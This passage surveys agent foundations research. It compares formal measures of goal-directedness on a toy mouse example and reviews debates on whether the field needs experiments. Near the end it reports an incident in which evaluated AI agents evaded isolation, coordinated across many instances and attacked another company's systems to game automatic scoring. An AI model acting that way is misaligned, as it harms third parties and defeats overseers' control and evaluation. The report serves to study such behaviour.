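Finally, people should be able to recognise a partial answer. The field's questions may stay open for decades, and without some sign of progress nobody can learn which methods are working. It helps if researchers who prefer different methods would agree that a result was progress.

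Altair's question about how stable goals are does well on all of these criteria. A logician can ask whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep its goals. A machine learning researcher can train a system further and see whether it still pursues the same goal, and a psychologist can follow people's ambitions over twenty years. The question excludes papers on the probability of unproved theorems or on what people value. A proof that agents of a certain kind keep their goals when they rewrite themselves would partly answer it, as would a convincing counterexample. An editor might want to specify what the goals are meant to be stable against, such as learning, self-modification or pressure from other agents.

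The wiki's last question is whether researchers could use the answers to its other questions to build something like the idealised learner AIXI, perhaps with theories written in first-order logic in place of its programs. This question rules out a lot of work, and partial answers should be easy to recognise. But it rests on the assumption that the way to understand agents is to improve one particular formal model. So although it is a good project for people who already use such models, it is a poor leading question for a field meant to attract other researchers too.

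"What even is an agent?", also on the wiki's list, has the opposite problem. Anybody can understand it, but if worms, thermostats and companies all count as agents, it excludes very little. It is also hard to say what a partial answer would be, since each new definition tends to fit the examples its author had in mind. A better version might be:

*What features of a system allow an observer to predict its behaviour in new circumstances from its goal?*

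If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and someone opens a window on a cold day, the thermostat's goal correctly predicts that the heating will come on. If someone unplugs the heater, the goal no longer predicts what happens, because the thermostat keeps signalling to a heater that has no power. A person who wanted a warm room would look for the plug. Something about the person, perhaps a rough idea of how heaters work, makes the goal a good predictor of behaviour across a wider range of changes. A researcher who identified that feature, and showed that the range shrinks without it, would have a partial answer to the question of what makes a goal predict behaviour. People could accept the result while still disagreeing about whether a thermostat is an agent.

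The new question excludes studies of a system's circuits that don't connect them to what the system pursues. Philosophers who think agency requires consciousness or moral responsibility will object that the rewritten question changes the subject, and to some extent it does. But an editor who adopts it can at least see what she is leaving out.

### Kwa's objection that specific problems should come first

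Kwa complained that the participants in the dialogue had spent their time on mentorship and grants instead of looking at the technical problems. He thought researchers with many viewpoints should first develop a sense of which problems matter, then try many approaches until one proves its value by solving several of those problems. He also thought that looking for newcomers to start entirely new agendas showed unwarranted helplessness.

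Kwa suggested some problems of his own. One is to find a sound notion of goals with limited scope. People have such goals all the time (someone who wants a cup of tea doesn't try to secure the world's tea supply), but nobody can say precisely what they are. Another is to study agents with incomplete preferences, which sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. He also wanted to know which existing techniques had achieved enough to justify their complexity.

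His target was partly a recruitment plan. MacDermott had argued that a mathematical theory of agency might be within reach because so few people had spent time looking for one, and he wanted experts from many subjects to try. He proposed a "Reverse MATS". MATS helps junior people enter alignment research, with senior researchers as mentors. In the reverse version, a junior person who knew the alignment literature would join an experienced researcher in a field such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection.

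The dialogue contains some support for Kwa's side. Gietelink Oldenziel said that academics join a new area when they can see that a problem is tractable, interesting and suited to methods they have already mastered. An information theorist can't see any of that from the question "How stable are goals?" She would need a smaller problem, with a known failed attempt and some idea of what success would look like. One participant replied to Kwa and agreed with him.

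The disagreement is smaller than it first seems, because Kwa also expects many approaches to the same problems. His objection is mainly a reason to publish a few specific problems under each leading question. The leading question is still useful because any list of specific problems will reflect the tools of the people who wrote it. A newcomer may know of a better problem that those people had no way to state. Newcomers do need some guidance, though. MacDermott gives the example of an outsider who builds a whole research plan without realising that the training signal is not necessarily the goal of the trained system.

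### Whether "agent" is the right word

A more radical objection is that the questions are about the wrong thing. In *"Foundations of Intelligent Systems" not "Agent Foundations"*, DragonGod doubts that "agent" is the right concept for the systems that will shape humanity's future. The most powerful AI systems at the time of writing didn't fit it cleanly, and DragonGod expected that future ones wouldn't either. Transformative AI might come from a model that simulates many characters without having goals of its own, or from a collection of specialised services. A theory that focused too much on agents might then explain little about the systems that mattered.

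Some of DragonGod's other reasons concern what people ought to build. DragonGod wants AI to amplify human thinking and doesn't want anyone to build strongly autonomous agents. This preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence against studying agents, since people who want to avoid building something also benefit from knowing what it is.

The prediction about future systems now looks partly wrong, because companies routinely deploy AI models as agents, but it could still be right about how those systems work internally. A well-written leading question allows for that possibility. For example, someone who asks which features make a goal useful for prediction could find that language models mostly lack them, which would be an important result in agent foundations. The objection is much stronger against a question such as "What decision theory should an AI agent use?", which assumes that there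 is an agent to advise.

The proposed replacement, "foundations of intelligent systems", is also very broad. DragonGod lists ten approaches that would belong under it, including embedded agency, HRAD, natural abstractions and research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and invites readers to suggest more. The new name would cover most of the older research and add the science of deep learning, so it would not help an organiser with 35 places decide whom to admit.

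Gietelink Oldenziel had wondered whether the name "agent foundations" was cursed, and had heard "What are minds", "what are agents", "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics" as alternatives. MacDermott suggested that "alignment theory" might be a better focus for academics from other subjects, because they could then decide whether agency was a good angle. "What are agents" defines the field by a question, while "alignment theory" defines it by its purpose and would include theoretical work that has nothing to do with agents.

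The commenter from MIRI preferred the name "agency foundations", but that name now has another use. LessWrong's *Agency Foundations* describes research on human and artificial agency, including how AI systems might reduce or increase people's control over the world. Using the name for the whole field would create new confusion about its scope. An organiser would probably do better to keep the name "agent foundations" and list the leading questions under it.

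### Whether there is a neat theory to find

Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Rice's wiki. He used it to describe a mindset that he thought lay behind much of MIRI's research. In his comparison, a realist about rationality thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

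Ngo doubted that a compact theory of agency exists, because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that anyone has built. He acknowledged as a counterpoint that human intelligence copes with many situations it never evolved for. If he was right, researchers could spend decades looking for a theory that doesn't exist.

Demski replied that he saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum, and that the difference mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists can't write the equation for fitness either, yet the concept is central to the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal. Agency researchers would be very glad to have a theory like that.

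Ngo then argued more precisely that, just as "fitness" is a useful idea but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, perfect rationality may not make sense either. He therefore objected to studying intelligence mainly by asking what happens as it increases without limit, and thought it better to start with how existing minds work. Demski partly agreed, and answered that logical induction was an attempt to start from an ideal and adapt it to reasoners with limited computing power. Ngo suspected that this approach would make little progress if the ideal itself was incoherent.

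This dispute is a reason to word the field's defining questions without assuming a neat answer. "How stable are goals?" is a sensible question even if the answer is a long list of conditions, whereas "What is the ideal decision theory?" is sensible only if there is one. Ngo's doubt would be a stronger objection to a definition that required mathematical results than to one that included careful observation of existing minds.

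Ngo now endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised, but this has not made him want a narrower range of evidence. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that the principles of agency are "scale-free", by which he seems to mean that they apply to large systems such as societies as well as to single minds. He concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on alignment.

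## Testing whether different methods address the same question

A question-based definition works only if people with different methods can answer the same question. Several researchers have given mathematical answers to "When is a system pursuing a goal?" One way to check is to apply their answers to a single toy system and see whether the results can support or contradict each other.

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes to it 90% of the time. A clockwork mouse, with a cheese sensor wired to its wheels, behaves in exactly the same way but can't learn. We can compare both with a perfect mouse, which always goes to the cheese, and a random mouse, which ignores it.

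The four methods below all draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people are justified in treating a system as if it had goals when this helps them predict its behaviour, but the methods' inventors disagree about what counts as helping.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, gives the two lists equal odds, and then applies Bayes' rule to a record of what the system did:

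P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over the agents, and M_d is the same average over the devices. A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device. A neural network that plays Go well is much easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

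In their experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons, while a device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent was above 99%. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favoured just as clearly. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36 steps, because that balloon was hard to reach.

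In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. The device description did better than any agent description with a single fixed goal, but worse than one that allowed occasional changes of goal. Whether the method classifies the triangle as an agent or a device therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer thought to list. Orseau and colleagues also chose all the paths themselves, so the experiments show only that the method can reproduce some reasonable intuitions.

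They didn't apply the method to the mouse, but their formulas are easy to use on it. Suppose there are 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side, and the mouse finds it nine times out of ten on both sides. The agent description has one unknown, the mouse's error rate. The device description has two, the rate at which the mouse turns left when the cheese is on the left and the rate at which it turns left when the cheese is on the right. If every value of these unknowns is equally likely beforehand, the record has a probability of 1 in 3,990 under the agent description and 1 in 12,100 under the device description. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore about 0.75, the same as for the clockwork mouse. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, it is about 0.85.

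If the random mouse finds the cheese five times out of ten on each side, the probability that it is an agent is still 0.66, and after 200 such trials it rises to about 0.85. This strange result occurs because the agent description allows any error rate, including 50%, so it fits a mouse that chooses at random, and it has fewer unknowns than the device description. In the 20-trial case, giving half of the device side's weight to a fair coin would lower the probability to about 0.32. Orseau and colleagues' own random path on the grid was classified as a device, with a probability of 0.92, so the problem isn't general, but it is a good reason to be careful with the lists.

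### Changing what the actions do

Even a complete record of what a system does can mislead us about whether it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions had different effects.

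To apply this definition, a researcher needs a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse, but theirs is on ice and chooses a direction without seeing the cheese. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets it the cheese in 70% of trials. An experimenter then lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 10% and lets the mouse learn of the change. If the mouse starts choosing left, its policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

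Other experiments distinguish goals from means. The mouse cares where it ends up only because the cheese might be there. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese the same wherever it goes, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is. The method produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent acts optimally in every situation. A mouse that errs a tenth of the time breaks that assumption. The method can still detect such a mouse, but without the guarantee against false positives.

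Kenton and colleagues work out their examples on paper, and some concern real designs. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions while another predicts how much reward they will bring. Someone who draws only the second component as an agent can wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. The causal experiments would prevent this mistake by revealing two agents. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the method mistakenly merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share a goal.

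Moving the cheese doesn't test whether a mouse that can see it is an agent. The experimenter should instead change the floor so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right. An ordinary mouse would learn to reach the cheese by turning away from it, while the clockwork mouse would keep turning towards it and mostly miss. By this definition, only the ordinary mouse is an agent, although the two behaved identically before the floor changed.

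Whether something counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. They say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same goes for the clockwork mouse and its engineer, and for an AI system that stopped learning after training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still bases its account of "functional agency" on this definition, while observing that people in AI apply looser conditions for agency than people who study humans.

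### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The researcher picks a candidate goal and considers every level of success at it, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, there is a policy that succeeds exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the improvement in prediction from using the best of these policies instead of guessing at random:

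MEG = max over these policies of the expected value of [log π(action) − log(1/number of options)]

Here π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action the system took. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

For the 90% mouse, the best of these policies goes to the cheese 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.469. A random guess between two options scores −1, so the mouse has a MEG of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect mouse and 0 for a random one. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time and get 0.19 with natural logarithms, which is about 0.28 bits.

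The clockwork mouse also has 0.531 bits, because the calculation uses only the mouse's behavior. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would get the same score, since its movements are just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. The player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. They calculated one score for the game's reward and another for the goal that a small neural network found to fit the behaviour best. With 10% of moves random, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1, in natural-log units. With 50% random, they fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% random, both were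 below 0.1.

In a second experiment, the player followed the best policy, and the researchers made the game easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the game's reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. It fell because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36 because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this behavior better than the game's reward did.

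For the one-square goal, the network's score averaged 34.3, which is less than the 37.8 for the real reward. A complete search that included the real reward would have scored at least 37.8, so the network must have missed the best fit. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound. The score also drops steeply, from 37.8 for the best policy to 2.4 when a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because the policies used to calculate MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents make serious and minor mistakes at the same rate, so the two methods could well give different results for a clumsy player of CliffWorld. This difference doesn't arise for the mouse, whose mistakes are all equally serious.

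MEG also depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. Any deterministic system has the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. If the researcher leaves out the variable the system is aiming at, the score can be misleadingly low. Calculating MEG requires running various policies in the environment and may be impractical for large systems.

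### Measuring how hard it is to do as well

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence deals differently with the goal of "doing exactly what this system does". She makes complicated goals count against the system. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if somebody can find a goal U and a set of beliefs about the environment such that every policy that achieves U at least as well has a complexity of at least

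C(U) + D + g

where C(U) is the complexity of the goal, and D is the extent to which the beliefs depart from a default that favours simple environments. In other words, g is large when the goal and the beliefs are simple but every way of doing equally well is complicated. The made-up goal fails because it is about as complex as the policy itself, which leaves g near zero.

Complexity here can include a program's length, the time and memory it needs to run, and the time and memory needed to produce it. A strong chess program should do well by this measure, because the rules and aim of chess fit on a page, but nobody knows of a program that is short, fast and good at the game.

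The mouse is so simple that its g is roughly zero, because the policy "go to the cheese" is about as short as the goal "get the cheese". A perfect mouse would score no higher, and neither would a clockwork one. g also has no exact value, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Kosoy points out that changing the language shifts the result by no more than a constant. That constant would hardly matter for a very complex policy, but it is larger than any score a mouse could get. She proposed the measure with a set of conjectures and no experiments, and later said that the formal version of one conjecture was probably false.

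### What happens when the methods have the same information

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Result | 90% mouse | Clockwork mouse | Random mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | A record of behaviour, lists of goals and devices | Probability of being an agent, here after 20 trials | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Causal test | Experiments that change what actions do | Diagram of decisions and goals | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
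| MEG | A policy, an environment, a candidate goal | Score in bits | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Kosoy's measure | A policy, a way to measure complexity | Difference in complexity | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The methods disagree most obviously about the clockwork mouse. But the causal test had extra information, because the experimenter had seen what each mouse does on a reversed floor. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that MEG could use this kind of information, but leave this to future work.

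In the toy system, suppose half of the trials use the normal floor and half use the reversed one. The ordinary mouse has learned to cope with both and gets the cheese 90% of the time on each, so its MEG is still 0.531 bits. The clockwork mouse gets the cheese 90% of the time on the normal floor but only 10% of the time on the reversed one. No single level of competence predicts these results better than a coin toss, so its MEG falls to 0. The researcher has to pool the trials to see this difference. On the reversed floor alone, the clockwork mouse would score 0.531 bits again, because MEG counts reliably missing the cheese as much as reliably finding it.

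The comparison of agents and devices changes in the same direction. With 40 trials, ten for each combination of floor and side, the probability of being an agent rises to about 0.975 for the ordinary mouse and drops to about 0.00003 for the clockwork one. The calculation allows the device a separate turning rate for each combination. Three of the four methods now agree about both mice.

That is encouraging for a question-based definition, because the three groups had been working on nearly the same question, roughly whether the goal would still predict the system's behaviour if circumstances changed. "When is a system pursuing a goal?" doesn't mention a change of circumstances, so each group could include one or not. An organiser who had used a wording that mentioned it would have found that the methods belong together.

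The agreement is less impressive because the methods do not have independent origins. MacDermott and his co-author Tom Everitt had both worked on "Discovering Agents", and most of the people who wrote the three papers were at DeepMind. All three methods also depend on the researcher having chosen cheese as the goal. If the list of goals included "turn towards the cheese", the clockwork mouse would be pursuing that goal on either floor.

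Even with the extra trials, the comparison of agents and devices gives the random mouse a probability of about 0.91 of being an agent, while its MEG is zero. These results can't both be good guides to whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese. Most people who use the Bayesian method would presumably accept that a mouse that moves by coin toss isn't pursuing it, and would add a coin to the list of devices. Comparing the methods would then have exposed a fault in how somebody applied one of them, which is the benefit Ammann expected from having several.

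Kosoy's measure concerns how hard it would be to match the system's performance. Reversing the floor doesn't affect it, since a program that copes with both floors is still very short. A chess program that had stopped learning could score highly on this measure and still fail the causal test, because it would keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules. These results would not conflict, because the two tests address different questions, even though both are described using the term "goal-directed".

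MEG and the causal test differ in a similar but smaller way. If a mouse can affect its hunger only by getting the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues prove that its MEG score for getting the cheese must be at least as high as its score for being full. A high score for cheese therefore doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake. An experimenter using the causal test could check whether it does by making the cheese useless against hunger and seeing whether the mouse still adapts its behavior to get it.

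### The choices an observer has to make

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency requires first making a set of choices, called a reference frame. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use in judging whether the system is the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

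They argue for each choice separately. When a person uses a stick, the agent could reasonably be defined to include the stick or exclude it. Kenton and colleagues had already said that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could look like one whose goal is 20 degrees, and a goal that rewards every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour. A fixed rule for turning towards cheese is adaptive in the sense that its output depends on where the cheese is, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes.

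For example, whether the clockwork mouse counted as an agent depended on whether the system included its engineer, and whether it was pursuing a goal depended on whether turning was on the list of goals.

Abel and colleagues go further and call these choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept. They describe their argument as philosophical and say that a formal proof is still to come. The argument shows that an observer has to choose, but some choices may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they suggest preferring frames that predict or explain more. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform. Physicists don't argue about this because they can convert one speed into the other. Agency researchers don't yet know how to convert between their frames.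 For now, Abel and colleagues' four choices are most useful as a list of things to check before concluding that two methods contradict each other.

### How to check that two approaches share a question

The comparison of the mice can be turned into a procedure that an editor could ask authors to follow or two speakers could use before a joint session.

1. Write the question in ordinary language, without the technical terms of either approach. (A good leading question already passes this test.)
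2. For each approach, list what the researcher has to supply and what they get back.
3. Note where each approach draws the boundary of the system, which variables and goals it allows, and what it counts as adapting.
4. Apply both approaches to one small system and to a few near copies of it, each of which differs in a single respect.
5. Wherever the results differ, give both approaches the same information and the same choices, and apply them again.
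6. If the results still differ, ask whether a sensible person could accept both. If she couldn't, the approaches share a question and at least one of them has gone wrong. If she could, they probably answer different questions.

Disagreement isn't a reason to separate two approaches. A contradiction that remains after the fifth step is better evidence of a shared question than agreement is, because two methods can easily agree about a mouse by accident. Accidental agreement is also why the near copies in the fourth step matter. With only the 90% mouse and the perfect mouse, nobody would have noticed that the causal test differs from the others.

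The procedure can be unfair to some approaches. Kosoy designed her measure for policies far more complex than a mouse's, so its failure to distinguish one mouse from another is little evidence against it. A chess program would suit her measure better, but MEG might then take too long to calculate, and nobody has a practical way to find the simplest program that plays equally well. When no small system suits both approaches, no one knows yet whether they address the same question. An organiser could still invite speakers from both and ask them to look for an example that both approaches can handle.

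The procedure also takes perhaps an afternoon for a toy system and much longer for a realistic one. It seems fairer to expect this work from people who claim that their method belongs to a field than from an editor with forty submissions to read.

### Agents and their models of the world

Recent work on world models is a good test of the procedure because it is clearly related to goals but starts from a different question. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They also give algorithms for recovering the model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to partially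 observable environments.

Richens and colleagues distinguish their work from other work by what the researcher starts with and what they recover, much as in the second step above. In planning, the researcher starts with a goal and a model of the world and works out a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher starts with a policy and a model and looks for the goal. *General agents contain world models* takes the policy and the goal as given and recovers the model. MEG is closest to inverse reinforcement learning, but it measures how far a system has a goal instead of identifying the goal.

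In the toy system, suppose an observer knows that the ordinary mouse wants cheese and that it has learned both floors, but can't see which floor is in use. If both floors were equally likely to begin with and the mouse turns away from the cheese, the odds are 9 to 1 that the floor is reversed. The observer learns about the world by watching the mouse. The clockwork mouse turns towards the cheese equally often on either floor, so the observer can't learn which floor is in use by watching it.

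The causal test detects this same difference, and a theorem connects the two. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that anyone who knows the best policy for a decision problem under every mixture of local changes to its environment could work out the complete causal structure of everything that affects the goal. This holds for almost all problems that meet their assumptions. A system that passed a very demanding version of the causal test would therefore have to contain that structure in some form. The two lines of work answer different questions, but a result in one can become a premise in the other, so an editor would have good reason to send papers on both to the same reviewers.

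The phrase "world model" is a much less reliable sign of a shared question. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply it to systems that predict the effects of actions, to video generators and to learned simulators, and some would say that a policy contains a world model implicitly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns models contained in a policy. It doesn't apply to a video generator that takes no actions, even if the papers on both have "world models" in their titles, because the generator has no policy from which to recover a model.

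## Deciding whether experiments and alignment goals belong in the definition

An editor can use a list of the field's main questions to judge whether a paper is on topic. She still has to decide whether an experiment can count as agent foundations, and whether the author has to be trying to align AI.

### Altair's case for working without experiments

In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that the field is neither mathematics nor ordinary science. Mathematicians can derive theorems from any axioms they like, even if the results describe nothing real, while scientists look for theories that explain what they observe. Altair wants to explain real agents, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He thinks this can work because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

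People often ask him what experiments he is planning, which to him is like asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. He can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist, and he expects them to be deadly by default, so he thinks nobody should build one to experiment on. He says existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

Altair also believes that decades of ordinary life and long conversations with other researchers have taught him enough facts about agents, but he lacks an understanding of those facts. Matter was different, because too many theories would have fitted everyday observation for it to lead anyone to the true one.

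Altair's model is computability theory, which studies what a machine could calculate given unlimited time. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, since nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have discovered it without knowing anything about transistors. Once someone had found the right definition of computation, researchers could make progress on important questions without checking their work against reality.

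Altair's historical claim is weaker. He writes that Alan Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers. Two readers, gjm and dsj, doubted this, and dsj recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. If dsj is right, Altair's best example of research between mathematics and science was actually mathematics, though Turing needed no experiments in either case.

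The essay's other comparisons support Altair's argument less than he needs. Cosmologists built a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first attempt. But the cosmologists had telescopes and the physicists had years of laboratory results, so both had new data even without experiments on the remote or dangerous thing itself. In their dialogue, Altair and Elizabeth compare agent foundations to chaos theory, which Altair also considers closer to mathematics than to science. Yet Edward Lorenz came across chaos while running a computer simulation of the weather.

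### The long reply and its answer

The longest criticism of the essay comes from an account that LessWrong now shows only as "[anonymous]". The critic is almost certainly sunwillrise, who writes as an outsider to AI safety. The critic mentions having posted the question "What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?", which the index page *Coherence Arguments* credits to sunwillrise.

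sunwillrise points out that researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to study. One is people. The other is current AI models, on which anyone can run cheap experiments as often as they like. If a theory of agency has nothing to say about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first really powerful AI. That system may well be a tangle of parts with no clearly separate goal, so a theory that fails on people because they are too messy would probably fail there too.

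Sunwillrise also doesn't accept that researchers already have the data they need. Some aspects of human behaviour look like the pursuit of a goal and others don't. Researchers would need to know which aspects of an AI model's behaviour look like the pursuit of a goal, and they can't find out by thinking about agents in general.

This is the reply's strongest point because it concerns the field's own questions, such as whether a particular network will keep its goal after another month of training.

 

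The remaining objections concern Altair's examples. People remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, so a list of famous successes makes pure theory look more reliable than it is. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define neatly. sunwillrise thinks most attempts to formalise a concept go less well than that, and that Altair assumes agency will be one of the easy cases.

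Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic, raised a similar doubt. A theory of agents might resemble computability theory, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some results but have to observe or simulate the rest. His example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolism to its size. Geoffrey West and others explained the law mathematically, using the networks that carry resources around the body, but they started from a surprising regularity that had already been observed. Bagiński thinks nobody yet knows which kind of theory agency will need. If he is right, a definition of the field shouldn't presuppose either.

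Another LessWrong user, aysja, answered that many basic scientific concepts did begin in thought, such as Einstein's work on simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments are also forgotten, and that a few great conceptual successes might be worth many failures.

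sunwillrise replied that those theories lasted only because scientists went on to test them, and that discarding ideas after a failed test is how science should work. The two positions are compatible. aysja's list is good evidence that a concept can start in somebody's head, though a list of successes can't tell a funder how often that happens. sunwillrise is right that someone has to test a concept before anyone relies on it. They mainly disagree about how long a researcher can reasonably go without a test.

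Altair took a more moderate position in later comments. By "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, and he was talking only about his work at the time. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years, he had nothing to test because he had no theory that made strong claims. He expected to need perhaps a few more years.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter puts it beyond the reach of experiments. Altair replied that he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples. That is a fair request, but if an editor made such predictions a requirement now, the definition would exclude most of the people trying to produce them.

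### Whether powerful agents exist yet

The premise of Altair's August 2025 essay, that powerful agents don't exist, already needs revising. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The following month, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

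Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

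Faults in the evaluation made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

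The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

Even so, it is now hard to argue that existing models don't show the phenomenon Altair wants to explain. These agents pursued an aim for days and found ways around obstacles. An observer who guessed that they wanted a passing score would have predicted their behaviour much better than one who knew only their instructions.

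Some old thought experiments now have real counterparts. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a program should treat an exact copy of itself. In the July incident, some agents with the same task formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. Others took part in trials that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. The agents ran on several different models, so they weren't all copies, but researchers who study cooperation between similar programs can now compare their theories with a real case.

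Other parts of Altair's argument still hold. None of these agents was a superintelligence, so a theory that fits them could fail for a much more capable system. His warning against building dangerous agents to learn from them looks more justified after an evaluation turned into an attack on another company. An incident also isn't a controlled experiment, because nobody varied one factor while keeping the others fixed.

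The messages also give some support to his claim that researchers lack understanding more than they lack data. One agent acted as a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Without a better account of where an agent's boundary lies, another 70,000 messages wouldn't settle whether there were 700 agents with similar goals or one large agent with 700 parts. But the messages provide a concrete case for studying that question, which reflection alone hadn't supplied.

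### Testing for goals inside a language model

Researchers can also run controlled experiments on the field's questions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model pursues a goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted each grid ten times, with ten grids for each combination of size and wall density.

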